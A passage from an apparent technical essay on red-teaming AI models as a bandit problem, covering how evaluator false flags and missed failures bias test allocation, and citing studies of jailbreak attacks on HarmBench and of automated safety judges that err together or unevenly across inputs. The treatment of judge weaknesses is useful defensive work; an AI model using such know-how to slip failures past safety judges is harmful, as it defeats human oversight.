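The best arm's own flag rate doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a flawless program checks the best arm and flags 1% of its tests, while the running example's evaluator checks a harmless arm and also flags 1%. The tester can still tell the arms apart, because the evaluator would flag 1.89% of the harmless arm's tests if that arm failed as often as the best one.

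For corrected Thompson sampling they prove that, for any small number η, regret is at most

(1 + η) × Σ Δᵢ ln T / kl(λᵢ, gᵢ(θ*)) + C,

where C depends on η, the failure rates and the maps but not on T. Regret therefore still grows only logarithmically, and the constant in front of ln T is the best possible. The proof follows Agrawal and Goyal's argument for ordinary Thompson sampling, with thresholds for converted draws in place of thresholds for the draws themselves. A corrected version of KL-UCB has the same long-run guarantee.

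These results require the tester to know each arm's map, and the map must either always rise or always fall. If it rose and then fell, two different failure rates could produce the same flag rate. A straight line meets this condition unless s equals f, which makes it flat. The line may slope downwards, as it does for an evaluator that flags harmless outputs more often than failures, provided the tester knows this.

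None of this helps much with 10,000 tests. The paper gives an explicit bound for the corrected KL-UCB rule that holds at any budget. For a harmless arm in the running example, the bound's long-run term is about 3,580 tests, but its remaining terms add well over 100,000.

*Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (Gajane, 2023) extends the corrected KL-UCB rule to failure rates that change at unknown times, as they might when a developer patches the system. The rule uses only results from a recent window of tests. The evaluator's error rates may also change, provided the tester always knows the current ones. Up to logarithmic factors, regret grows with the square root of the budget. But for 10,000 tests and one change, the recommended window is only about 135 tests. With 100 arms, that is little more than one test per arm, far too few to detect a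 1% failure rate even without false flags.

### How false flags and rarity combine

Without false flags, ruling out a harmless arm takes about ln T / p tests, where p is the best arm's failure rate. One flag then proves that an arm isn't harmless. With false flags, a harmless arm can be flagged too, so the tester has to judge whether it is flagged as often as the best arm would be.

In n tests, a harmless arm draws nf flags on average, with a standard deviation of √(nf(1 − f)). If it failed at rate p, it would draw another n(s − f)p. The tester can rule the arm out only when this difference is large compared with the random variation. The difference grows in proportion to n and the variation only with √n, so the number of tests needed grows with the square of the ratio between them:

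f(1 − f) / ((s − f)² p²).

The KL divergence supplies the missing factor. When p is well below f, the two flag rates are close together, and their divergence is approximately the squared difference divided by 2f(1 − f). The number of tests needed to rule out the harmless arm is then about

2f(1 − f) ln T / ((s − f)² p²).

Making failures ten times rarer now multiplies the number of tests by about 100 instead of 10.

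The approximation is inaccurate at p = 1%, which equals f in the running example. For T = 10,000, it gives about 2,300 tests, while the exact divergence gives 3,580, about four times the 916 needed without evaluator errors. The approximation is closer at p = 0.1%, where it gives 230,000 tests and the exact divergence gives 244,000, about 26 times the 9,200 needed without errors.

In the running example, ruling out all 90 harmless arms would take about 320,000 tests, and ruling out the nine 0.1% arms would take another 41,000. The opening phase, which lasts roughly K/kl tests, grows from 9,950 tests to about 39,000, so after 10,000 tests the tester would still be early in it. By a rough calculation, after 100 tests on every arm, Thompson sampling with a flat prior would give the best arm only about 3% of the next choices on average.

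False flags also change regret. Without them, ruling out a harmless arm means missing ln T failures, or about 9.2, no matter how rare failures are. With them, it means missing 36 failures when p is 1% and 244 when p is 0.1%, so the number missed per harmless arm rises as failures become rarer. With 100 arms and a best rate of 1%, false flags raise the number of tests needed before the long-run formula becomes informative from 120,000 to about 510,000. With a best rate of 0.1%, they raise it from 1.4 million to about 47 million.

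Gajane and colleagues also give a simpler bound on regret, with the KL divergence replaced by a squared difference:

Σ 2 ln T / (Δᵢ (s − f)²).

For a harmless arm in the running example, this bound allows about 233,000 tests, 65 times the figure from the KL divergence. Part of the excess is a factor of four that the inequality behind the bound doesn't require. The rest arises because that inequality must also hold for flag rates near one half, where yes-or-no results vary most. At a 1% flag rate, the variance of a verdict is about 25 times smaller, so when flags are rare, the simpler bound greatly overstates how many tests evaluator errors add.

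### Missed failures cost much less

An evaluator that misses failures but never flags harmless outputs only scales the failure rate down. With f = 0, an arm's flag rate is sθ, a harmless arm draws no flags at all, and the number of tests needed is about

ln T / (sp).

In the running example, a sensitivity of 90% raises the number of tests needed from 916 to about 1,020. An evaluator that missed half of all failures would need 1,840, still about half of what the running example's evaluator needs.

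An evaluator with no false positives would be as useful for ruling out a harmless arm if it caught only 26% of failures at p = 1%, or 4% at p = 0.1%. This comparison covers only what the tester learns about the arms. Someone who wants to read and fix the failures would still miss most of them.

It is therefore often worth making an evaluator stricter, accepting more missed failures in exchange for fewer false flags. Suppose a stricter setting reduces the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and sensitivity from 90% to 50%. The number of tests needed falls from 3,580 to 2,870 at p = 1%, and from 244,000 to 98,000 at p = 0.1%.

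*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends checking s − f, known as Youden's J, before trusting any corrected estimate, because the correction becomes unstable when J is small. For choosing an evaluator when failures are rare, J alone can mislead. The stricter setting has a J of 0.50, compared with 0.89 before, yet it takes fewer tests. A better measure for very rare failures is

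(s − f)² / (f(1 − f)),

which is about 249 for the stricter setting and 80 for the original one.

The judges in Gao's comparison do much worse than either. At p = 1%, ruling out one harmless arm would take about 38,000 tests with the trained classifier and about 79,000 with the better of the two language models that rarely flagged harmless outputs. Both figures assume that the error rates stay the same when nearly all outputs are harmless.

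### Measuring the error rates

Testers usually estimate f and s by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing these labels with the evaluator's verdicts. Mistakes in these estimates affect any failure rate the tester reports, but they don't affect which arms the tester chooses if the evaluator has the same error rates on every arm and the prior is flat.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of a corrected estimate. Written for failure rates, with λ for the flag rate, it is approximately

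[λ(1 − λ)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of tests, m₀ the number of labelled harmless outputs and m₁ the number of labelled failures. The three terms come from the limited number of tests, the uncertainty about f and the uncertainty about s. When failures are rare, the factor θ² makes the last term tiny.

Suppose the tester runs all 10,000 tests on the best arm, whose true failure rate is 1%, and has labels for 1,000 harmless outputs and 100 failures. The estimated failure rate has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points, and more than four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about f. For an arm with a true failure rate of 0.1%, the standard error would be 0.37 points, nearly four times the rate itself. Reducing f's contribution to the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 50,000 labelled harmless outputs.

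For the best arm, the formula gives a preferred ratio of about 33 labelled harmless outputs to each labelled failure, which is convenient because nearly every output in such a campaign is harmless. Too few labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated its judge's specificity (1 − f) on one film dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

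The estimate can be negative even when the tester knows f exactly. In the running example, a harmless arm has a 37% chance of drawing no flags in 100 tests, and the formula then gives a failure rate of −1.1%. The posterior for the failure rate avoids this because its prior rules out negative rates.

Sensitivity and the flag rate must also be measured on the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language-model judge that monitored transaction agents in production. The judge caught about a fifth of the failure patterns, but its flag rate was a share of individual conversation turns. Correcting the flag rate with that sensitivity therefore showed only the rough size of the undercount. When the judge flagged nothing, its verdicts alone could not put any limit on the true rate.

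Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate, but apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, f is more than half of even the best arm's flag rate.

### Asking for a second verdict

A tester can also reduce the false-positive rate by sending each output to two evaluators and counting a failure only if both flag it. Suppose each evaluator has the running example's 1% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity, and their mistakes are independent both among harmless outputs and among failures. The combined false-positive rate is then 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and the combined sensitivity is 90% of 90%, or 81%.

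The table shows how many tests it takes to rule out a harmless arm, with ln T fixed at 9.2, its value for 10,000 tests. Precision is the fraction of flags on the best arm that are real failures.

| Best arm's failure rate | Tests, no evaluator errors | Tests, one verdict | Tests, two verdicts | Precision, one verdict | Precision, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 131 | 110 | 91% | 99.9% |
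| 1% | 916 | 3,580 | 1,200 | 48% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 244,000 | 15,600 | 8% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 92,000 | 23 million | 425,000 | 0.9% | 45% |

At a failure rate p of 1%, the second verdict removes nearly 90% of the extra tests that evaluator errors cause. At 0.01%, p equals the new false-positive rate, and the number of tests is again more than four times what a perfect evaluator would need.

The second verdict adds little work because the tester needs it only for outputs that the first evaluator flagged, which is about 102 outputs if the tester splits the 10,000 tests equally. The expected number of false flags drops from 100 to one, while the expected number of true failures caught falls only from 1.7 to 1.5. Precision over the whole campaign rises from 1.7% to about 61%.

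A confirmed flag is also much stronger evidence about its arm than a single flag. In the simplified example, one arm fails 1% of the time and the other 99 never fail. If one evaluator flags the output of an arm's first test, the probability that the arm is the failing one rises from 1% to 1.9%. If both evaluators flag it, the probability rises to 45%. Under the Beta(0.03, 180) prior, a double flag multiplies the arm's mean failure rate by about 20, compared with 1.5 for a single flag.

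The second evaluator can be a person. When an unusual rise in the measured rate sets off an alert, Dobi and colleagues label the same items again and send the flagged items that most influence the estimate to experts. In the running example, ruling out a harmless arm would take about 1,020 tests if a person who never erred checked every flag.

Running the test again doesn't serve the same purpose, because it produces a new output, and even on the best arm that output is harmless 99% of the time. If the tester required flags on two separate runs, almost every true failure would go uncounted.

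Counting a failure when *either* of two evaluators flags the output raises sensitivity to 99% but nearly doubles the false-positive rate, so the tester would need about 4,990 tests at p = 1%. Requiring three evaluators to all flag the output takes slightly more tests than requiring two out of two at p = 1%, but fewer at p = 0.1%, where false flags matter more. Requiring a majority of three takes only about 1,060 tests at p = 1% and detects 97% of true failures. But it needs at least two verdicts on every output, which may take more resources than the saved tests would have.

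These figures depend on the evaluators making independent mistakes. If the same harmless outputs mislead both evaluators, the false-positive rate stays near 1% no matter how many flags the tester requires.

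## Evaluators whose errors are unknown or differ between inputs

Testers often don't know an evaluator's error rates for each kind of input. For example, a classifier might flag harmless answers about chemistry more often than harmless answers about travel. A bandit that counts flags as failures can then allocate tests to the wrong arm.

Suppose arm A truly fails in 1% of tests. The evaluator has a 0.5% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity on arm A's outputs, so it flags about 1.4% of them. Arm B never fails, but the evaluator flags 3% of its outputs because they look suspicious.

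If the tester enters flags as failures, Thompson sampling gives most tests to B. A has the lower flag rate, so the ln T / kl formula gives roughly the number of tests it gets. The KL divergence between 1.4% and 3% is about 0.0055, so in 10,000 tests A gets roughly 1,700 and the tester finds 17 of the 100 available failures. Splitting the tests equally would find 50. With a million tests, A would still get only about 2,500, so the tester would find just eight more true failures, while regret would grow to nearly 10,000.

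The rarer the failures, the smaller the difference in false-positive rates that can cause this. In the running example, the evaluator flags the best arm in 1.89% of tests, so it would flag a harmless arm with a false-positive rate of 2% more often. If the best arm failed only once in 1,000 tests, a rate of 1.1% would be enough. Only one of the 90 harmless arms needs a high enough rate. If their rates vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest will be about 2% on average.

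### Why more tests don't settle it

More tests measure the flag rates more precisely, but the flag rates don't determine the failure rates. B's 3% could come from an arm that never fails and an evaluator with a 3% false-positive rate, or from an arm that fails 2.8% of the time and an evaluator with a 0.5% false-positive rate. A's 1.4% could also consist entirely of false flags.

The tester would see the same kind of results in two different situations: either A fails 1% of the time and B never fails, or B fails 2.8% of the time and A never fails. Any rule that uses only flags will, on average, split its tests the same way in both. Over 10,000 tests, even the split that best protects against both possibilities misses about 74 failures in either one.

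Ao, Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026). They study how to find the best of several customer-service systems when a language model scores the transcripts. If the model's bias can differ between systems, no procedure that uses only its scores can guarantee finding the best one, even with unlimited scores. They add that more scores can increase confidence in the wrong choice.

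Extra data can even make the answer worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a cheap judge compared items in pairs, and a statistical model that allowed for its bias tried to recover the top few. With about 200 comparisons chosen for this purpose, the model recovered 89% of the true top items. With all 870 comparisons, it recovered 76%. (The 200 was the best budget in hindsight, so a tester couldn't count on stopping there.)

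An unknown error rate does less damage if it is the same for every arm, because counting flags still puts the arms in the right order. But Sellke and Valiant's guarantee of making at most twice as many mistakes as any other rule no longer applies, because it requires independent arms and the shared error rate links them. Suppose the tester knows that the false-positive rate is either 0.5% or 3% on every arm, and the first arm draws 30 flags in 1,000 tests. Those flags could all be false positives. If a second arm then draws only five flags in 1,000 tests, a 3% false-positive rate is almost impossible, so some of the first arm's flags almost certainly came from real failures, and its estimated failure rate rises.

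If each arm has its own unknown error rate, and these rates are independent, the guarantee still holds for a tester with the right prior. But the guarantee is vacuous when the tester can't identify the best arm from the flags, because even the best rule may then test the wrong arm half the time.

### Corruption budgets

One branch of bandit theory allows for wrong results without knowing their cause. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, imagine an adversary who shifts the arms' expected results before each test. The cost of doing so is the largest shift on any arm, and the costs over the whole campaign can't add up to more than C. The tester doesn't know C, and regret still counts true results. For an algorithm called SAMBA, they prove a regret of order

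K ln T / Δ + C/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. Earlier work had shown that no rule can avoid a term proportional to C.

SAMBA starts with an equal selection probability for each arm. A failure on the leading arm lowers the probabilities of the others, and a failure on any other arm raises that arm's probability. Each update uses only the current probabilities and the latest result. A burst of wrong verdicts therefore affects the probabilities once, and later correct results gradually reverse its effect.

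The correct results can never do this when the bias is constant. In the two-arm case, the evaluator shifts B's expected result by three percentage points in every test, so C is 0.03T, which is 300 for 10,000 tests and 3,000 for 100,000. The tester can miss at most 0.01T, a third as much, so even a bound of exactly C, without the division by Δ, would be uninformative at any budget.

The corruption term is also divided by the gap Δ, so a gap of 0.01 makes it 100C. Liu and colleagues call their result asymptotically optimal because they treat Δ as a constant. CBARBAR, another algorithm in their comparison, has an extra factor of ln T in its first term, but its corruption term is only of order C.

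The budget C also includes errors that don't change the order of the arms. In the running example, every harmless arm has the same 1% false-positive rate, which adds 0.01 to C per test. Over 10,000 tests, C reaches 100, which equals the total number of failures available. Corruption budgets are better suited to temporary faults in long campaigns. If a software error made the evaluator flag everything in one batch of 200 tests, C would be about 200. That exceeds the 100 failures available in 10,000 tests but is small compared with the 10,000 available in a million.

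In *CRIMED*, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) consider budget-based bounds unfit for large amounts of corruption. They instead assume that a constant share ε of the results is corrupted in any way. Regret can still grow logarithmically if the tester knows an upper limit on ε below one half and the gaps between arms are large enough. For yes-or-no verdicts, however, corrupting a share ε can hide any gap up to ε/(1 − ε), so corrupting 1% of the verdicts can hide a gap of one percentage point.

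They also prove that no rule can guarantee logarithmic regret unless ε has a known limit. Two arms would look identical if half of each arm's results came from the other. Their algorithm estimates each arm's average by its median, which suits the bell-shaped results they analyse. The median wouldn't work for rare flags, because it is "no flag" for every arm that the evaluator flags less than half the time.

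### What human labels show about automated judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) measured how judges' errors vary across attacks and models. The study drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a standard test set of harmful requests, and ran five attack methods against four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs (another passage gives 6,442) on a scale from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counted as harmful. The scale measured compliance, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run.

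The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. In a check of 90 assignments, 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels agreed. They compared these labels with those from four automated judges: Aegis-Guard, a HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

People labelled only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The researchers reasoned that most attempts end in an obvious refusal, so labelling the unflagged outputs would use up the budget and reveal few errors. The labels therefore measure StrongREJECT's precision but not how many failures it missed. They also make the other four judges look worse than they would on a normal mix of outputs, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the set.

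Even the precision is uncertain, because the paper's figures conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, which fits the counts. A person would read between four and five flags for each real failure if the counts are right, and fewer than two if the percentages are right.

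For the main comparison, the study kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack, 2,746 outputs in total. Guessing would be right half the time, and many of the judges did little better. On plain requests with no attack, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. So the same judge had different error rates on different models even with no attack, and the effect of each attack also varied by model.

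Changing the threshold for flagging an output didn't help much. The study measured how often JailJudge scored a random harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one. The rate ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, compared with 50% by chance. Restricting the set to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a caption.

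These errors changed which attack looked best. On Gemma-3-1B, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before correction. After the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision for that attack, Best-of-N had the lowest. A tester who treated the attacks as arms and counted flags would have favoured Best-of-N, just as Thompson sampling favours arm B.

Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the usual scoring counts a request as broken if the judge flags any of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless outputs would produce ten false flags on average, so nearly every request would count as broken. The study recommends collecting several flags per request before counting it as broken. If precision were 22% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one real failure would rise from 22% with one flag to 92% with ten.

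Multiplying by precision only partly corrects the ranking, because it gives sθ, the rate of failures the evaluator caught, not the failure rate θ. An attack would still rank too low if the evaluator often missed its harmful outputs. The study can't show how often this happened, because nobody labelled the unflagged outputs.

*SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models follow the norms of research integrity, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five ways of framing the request, and the judges agreed with the majority label in 90.8% and 91.5% of cases. These newer judges did better than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but their sample was easier because nobody had filtered it for flags, which probably explains part of the difference. They still disagreed with the majority label about 9% of the time, far more often than the best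 arm fails in the running example. Agreement was lowest for requests with a concealed purpose, so a tester who used the five framings as arms would face unequal error rates.

### Panels that agree on the wrong answer

The obvious safeguard is to use several judges. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, had three language models vote on whether a weak target model had failed, and a fourth model decided split votes. The panel confirmed a failure for all 45 starting prompts. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time. (These percentages fit the 30 prompts of an earlier pilot. The vote counts for all 45 imply 87% to 91%.)

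High agreement means little when nearly every verdict is the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what two judges would reach if each voted at random at its usual rate. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On Khandelwal's panel it was between −0.05 and −0.11. The same problem arises at the other extreme, when failures are rare. Two evaluators that each flag 1% of outputs at random will agree on about 98% of them.

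The judges never split on reasoning prompts, but they split on two of the 15 tool-use prompts and five of the 15 instruction-following prompts. Only seven votes in the whole study were for "no failure", so in each of the seven splits one judge voted "no failure" and the other two voted "failure". Nobody checked the verdicts by hand, so it isn't clear whether the lone judge was wrong.

A panel can also be nearly unanimous and still wrong, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found on several requests. The study also examined outputs on which every other judge had disagreed with the human label. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy wouldn't drop. Wrong human labels could account for some of the drop, since they make every judge look mistaken at once.

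The two newer judges in *SciIntBench* also seem to share mistakes. If each disagreed with people about 9% of the time independently of the other, the two would agree on at most about 84% of the responses, but they agreed on 96%.

Shared mistakes quickly reduce the value of a second verdict. In the running example, ruling out a harmless arm takes about 3,580 tests with one evaluator and about 1,200 with two whose errors are independent. If, when one evaluator wrongly flags an output, the other does too half the time, the combined false-positive rate is 0.5% instead of 0.01%, and about 2,800 tests are needed. If the other does so a tenth of the time, about 1,560 are needed.

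In the two-arm case, the second evaluator has to disagree with the first specifically on B. If each evaluator independently catches 90% of A's failures, both flag at least 0.81% of A's outputs. The share of B's outputs flagged by both falls below that level only if the second evaluator flags fewer than about 27% of the B outputs that the first flagged falsely. If one language model falsely flags B's outputs because of their subject, another may well do the same.

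### Having people confirm the flags

A person can read each flagged output before the tester updates the posterior, so that the tester counts only confirmed failures. In the two-arm case, A produces confirmed failures in 0.9% of tests and B produces none. Ruling out B takes about 1,020 of the 10,000 tests, and the rest go to A.

The table shows the expected number of true failures, including those the evaluator misses. It uses the long-run formula for the number of tests given to the weaker arm, so the figures for Thompson sampling are approximate.

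| Budget | Thompson sampling, unchecked flags | Equal shares | Thompson sampling, confirmed flags | Always testing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 500 | 987 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 5,000 | 9,985 | 10,000 |

With 10,000 tests, a person reads about 156 flagged outputs, of which 31 come from B. Ao and colleagues use 20 cents as an example price for a human review, so all 156 reviews would cost about $31. Reviews of long agent transcripts would cost more, but there would still be few of them.

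The labels also show how the evaluator's errors differ between arms. If a person has rejected 30 flags from 1,000 tests of B, the estimated false-positive rate is 3%, with a standard error of about half a point. A random sample would need 1,000 labels to give as small a standard error, since a person would learn nothing new from nearly all of B's unflagged outputs. Once the tester knows an arm's precision, a person can read fewer of its flags. But 20 labelled flags from A would give an estimated precision of 65% with a standard error of 11 points, and the estimate becomes outdated if the arm's inputs change.

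This takes more flags than the running example provides. If the arms get equal shares of the tests, each produces only about one flag, which is too few to estimate anything for that arm alone. The tester could combine arms that seem similar, but this assumes that the evaluator makes similar mistakes on them, and it makes the arms' estimates depend on one another.

Confirming flags also takes time, and if the tester enters "no flag" verdicts immediately while flags wait for review, the arms with the most pending flags look safer than they are. The tester can avoid this by holding back all the results from a batch until its reviews are finished. In Ao and colleagues' method, late reviews don't increase the cost or the risk of naming the wrong arm, and they delay the decision by at most the longest review delay.

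Human mistakes also matter when failures are rare enough. If a person wrongly confirms 5% of the false flags on B, B appears to fail in 0.15% of tests. That is well below A's 0.9%, but an arm that truly fails once in 1,000 tests would produce confirmed failures in only 0.09% of tests and rank below B.

Confirmation can't recover failures that the evaluator never flagged. Suppose one arm fails in 1% of tests but the evaluator catches only 20% of those failures, while another fails in 0.3% and the evaluator catches 90%. Their confirmed rates are 0.2% and 0.27%, so Thompson sampling settles on the second arm.

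### Looking for missed failures

The only direct way to find missed failures is for someone to read unflagged outputs, most of which contain no failure. When the evaluator catches 90% of an arm's failures and the arm fails in 1% of tests, about one unflagged output in 1,000 contains a missed failure. A person would have to read nearly 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If the evaluator caught only 20%, about 370 would be enough. Even at 370 labels per arm, checking 100 arms would take 37,000 labels, far more than the 10,000 tests in the whole campaign.

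Labels must be combined carefully when some outputs are sampled more heavily than others. Suppose a person reads every flagged output from 1,000 tests of A, plus a random 2% of the unflagged outputs. Nine of the roughly 34 outputs read are failures, or about 27%, although A fails only 1% of the time. Ao and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind can stay wrong even with infinitely many human reviews, because the reviewed outputs aren't a random sample.

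Their repair is to weight each correction by the inverse of its probability of review. If F is the evaluator's score for an output, Y is the person's verdict and π is the known probability that a person reviews the output, the tester uses

F + (Y − F)/π

for reviewed outputs and F for the rest. A false flag that a person is certain to check becomes 0. A missed failure that had a 2% chance of review counts as 50, to make up for the 49 similar ones that nobody read. On average this gives the right failure rate for each arm, no matter how the evaluator's errors vary.

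But the weights make the estimate very unstable when failures are rare. In 1,000 tests of A, the evaluator misses one failure on average. A 2% audit usually doesn't find it, and the estimate is then about nine failures. When the audit does find it, the estimate jumps to about 59. This alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about seven failures, though the audit was meant to account for only one missed failure.

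Ao and colleagues' algorithm, PP-LUCB, focuses tests on the leading arm and its closest rivals, and concentrates reviews where the judge is least reliable. In simulations, choosing reviews this way cut total cost by about half compared with reviewing every arm at the same rate. On a task of sorting customer-support tickets, the algorithm found the best model in all 40 trials with 90% lower review costs. PP-LUCB is designed to identify the best arm with a chosen level of confidence, rather than to collect as many failures as possible during testing.

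Random audits remain valid even when every judge makes the same mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this by raising the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and making all the judges fail together on about 8% of the items. Its confidence intervals remained valid in both cases because they rely on the random audits. The judges' accuracy affects only how many human labels are needed. The paper used 500 to 1,500 human labels, or 5% to 15% of the items. A 5% audit of the running example under equal shares would include a true failure only about one time in ten.

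*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to plan how many human labels to buy, based on how well the judge's ratings predict them. It also points out that evaluators usually discard human labels after checking a judge, even though those labels could help estimate the result.

### Combining a cheap signal with a reliable one

Multi-fidelity bandits treat the judge and the person as two sources of results for the same arm, one cheap and biased and the other expensive and accurate. In the standard version, the tester knows a limit ζ on the difference between an arm's average result from the cheap source and its true average. The tester uses the cheap source to eliminate arms that are clearly bad and the expensive one to decide among the rest. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures regret in cost, so each query of a weaker arm counts in proportion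 to its price.

The tester chooses arms by a UCB rule. Each arm has an upper confidence bound from each source, and its index is the lower of the two after ζ is added to the cheap source's bound. The tester queries the cheap source until the random error in its estimate is below a set threshold, then switches to the expensive source.

When failures are rare, ζ can easily be large enough to make an evaluator's flags useless. For the evaluator in the two-arm case, ζ would have to be at least three percentage points. The upper limit on any arm's failure rate is then at least 3%, while the best arm fails only 1% of the time, so flags can never rule out an arm, and every arm would need human verdicts.

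False flags can only raise an arm's flag rate, so an arm's failure rate can't be higher than its flag rate divided by the evaluator's sensitivity. If the evaluator catches at least 90% of failures on every arm, an arm that it flags in 0.5% of tests can't fail more than 0.56% of the time. The tester can therefore rule out an arm with a low flag rate without any human labels, but a person still has to check the arms with high flag rates. Confirming that a flag rate is this low takes thousands of tests, and the bound may not hold if sensitivity is much lower on some arms.

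Lu and colleagues study a cheap source that becomes more accurate with use, such as a judge that learns from feedback. When the random error reaches the threshold, their rule checks whether a few more cheap queries would reduce the possible bias enough to justify their cost. The rule limits these extra queries so that together they cost no more than one expensive query. For arms in the intermediate range, a fixed number of cheap queries can then replace a number of expensive ones that grows with ln T. But the tester must know in advance how the limit on the bias shrinks for every arm. A judge whose errors nobody has measured doesn't meet that condition, and repeated use alone won't make it more accurate.

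Ao and colleagues don't assume any known limit on the bias. In their setting, a judge scores every test, and the tester then decides whether to pay for a human review. This is closer to adversarial testing, where the judge and a person can both evaluate the same output without another run.

### Scores that arrive before the choice

Sometimes evaluators score items before the learner chooses among them. For example, a platform may have automated scores for thousands of posts and must decide which ones people should review. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (Garcelon, Avadhanula and colleagues, 2021) models this situation. In each round, several evaluators score all the available items, the learner picks K of them, and only then learns their true values. In adversarial testing, the items could be outputs waiting for human review.

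The learner favors items with high scores, which the evaluators are more likely to have overrated, so the items it picks are a biased sample for estimating the evaluators' accuracy. Garcelon and colleagues avoid this by picking items at random in a small share of rounds and using only those rounds to learn how scores relate to true values. If that share is T^(−1/3) over T rounds, regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds, the learner would pick at random in about 460.

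If each evaluator's average score is proportional to the true value, the learner doesn't need random rounds. An evaluator's average score over all items shows how strongly it responds to true values, up to a factor shared by all evaluators, and so the factor doesn't affect the ranking. The learner gives more weight to evaluators that respond strongly and have little noise. Regret falls to order √T, again up to logarithmic factors, although the learner ignores the true values it has observed.

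In both cases, regret compares the learner with an oracle that knows how the evaluators behave but sees only their scores, not which items are truly worst. The results require that the learner know how noisy each evaluator is and that each evaluator have the same error pattern for every item. The second requirement excludes the two-arm case, where the evaluator makes more mistakes on B.

Proportional scores are also a poor model when failures are rare, because most of an evaluator's average score then comes from false flags. An evaluator with more false flags therefore seems to respond more strongly. Suppose two evaluators have 90% sensitivity, but one has a 0.1% false-positive rate and the other 1%. At the running example's failure rates, the method would give them about the same weight, although the first deserves about ten times as much.

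The method for proportional scores still did well on real data that didn't fit its assumptions exactly. Garcelon and colleagues used the scores of four classifiers to choose user-reported social-media posts for review over 2,000 rounds. The method selected posts with a total severity of 90,791, compared with 30,076 for random selection. The rules that assumed a particular curved relation between scores and severity mostly reached about 53,400, probably because the curve didn't fit the data. Because the posts had already been reported, harmful content was presumably much more common among them than failures are in a well-defended system.

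## Goals other than the number of failures found

Regret counts every true failure equally, including repeats of one the tester has already seen. If the best arm in the running example is a single prompt, the 100 failures from testing only that prompt are probably all instances of the same defect, and a developer could have started fixing it after the first.

A tester may instead want to find many different failures, identify the arm that fails most often, estimate failure rates, or support a claim that failures are absent. For each goal, the table shows roughly how to divide 10,000 tests among the arms if each failing arm contains one defect. The figures are calculated from the true failure rates, which the tester doesn't know, and assume the evaluator is always right.

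| Goal | Best arm | Each 0.1% arm | Each arm that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most failures | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Different failures | until it fails, about 100 | until it fails, about 1,000 | 0 |
| Naming the best arm | 660 | 140 | 90 |
| Average failure rate | 2,590 | 820 | 0 |
| Evidence of absence | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### Finding different failures

If each failing arm contains one defect, the tester should drop an arm as soon as it fails. A tester who knew the failure rates would find about 9.2 of the ten defects this way. A tester who split the tests equally among the arms would find about 1.5, and one who tested only the best arm would find one.

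Dropping an arm after one failure is a mistake if the arm is a family containing many different failures. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies this case. In its motivating example, the operators of a power grid have a few minutes to find out which of more than 100,000 possible faults could bring the grid down. They have several programs that suggest faults at random, each from its own distribution. They must decide which program to run next, and finding the same dangerous fault again has no value.

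In adversarial testing, each program corresponds to a family that supplies inputs at random, and each input either always fails or never does. A family's value is the chance that its next input produces a failure nobody has seen yet. The tester can estimate this chance with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on German ciphers in the Second World War:

number of failing inputs seen exactly once / number of tests.

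Suppose families A and B have each been tested 200 times. A has produced 20 failures, all from the same input, and B has produced four, each from a different input. Thompson sampling on failure rates would strongly favour A, but the estimated chance of finding a new failure is zero for A and 2% for B.

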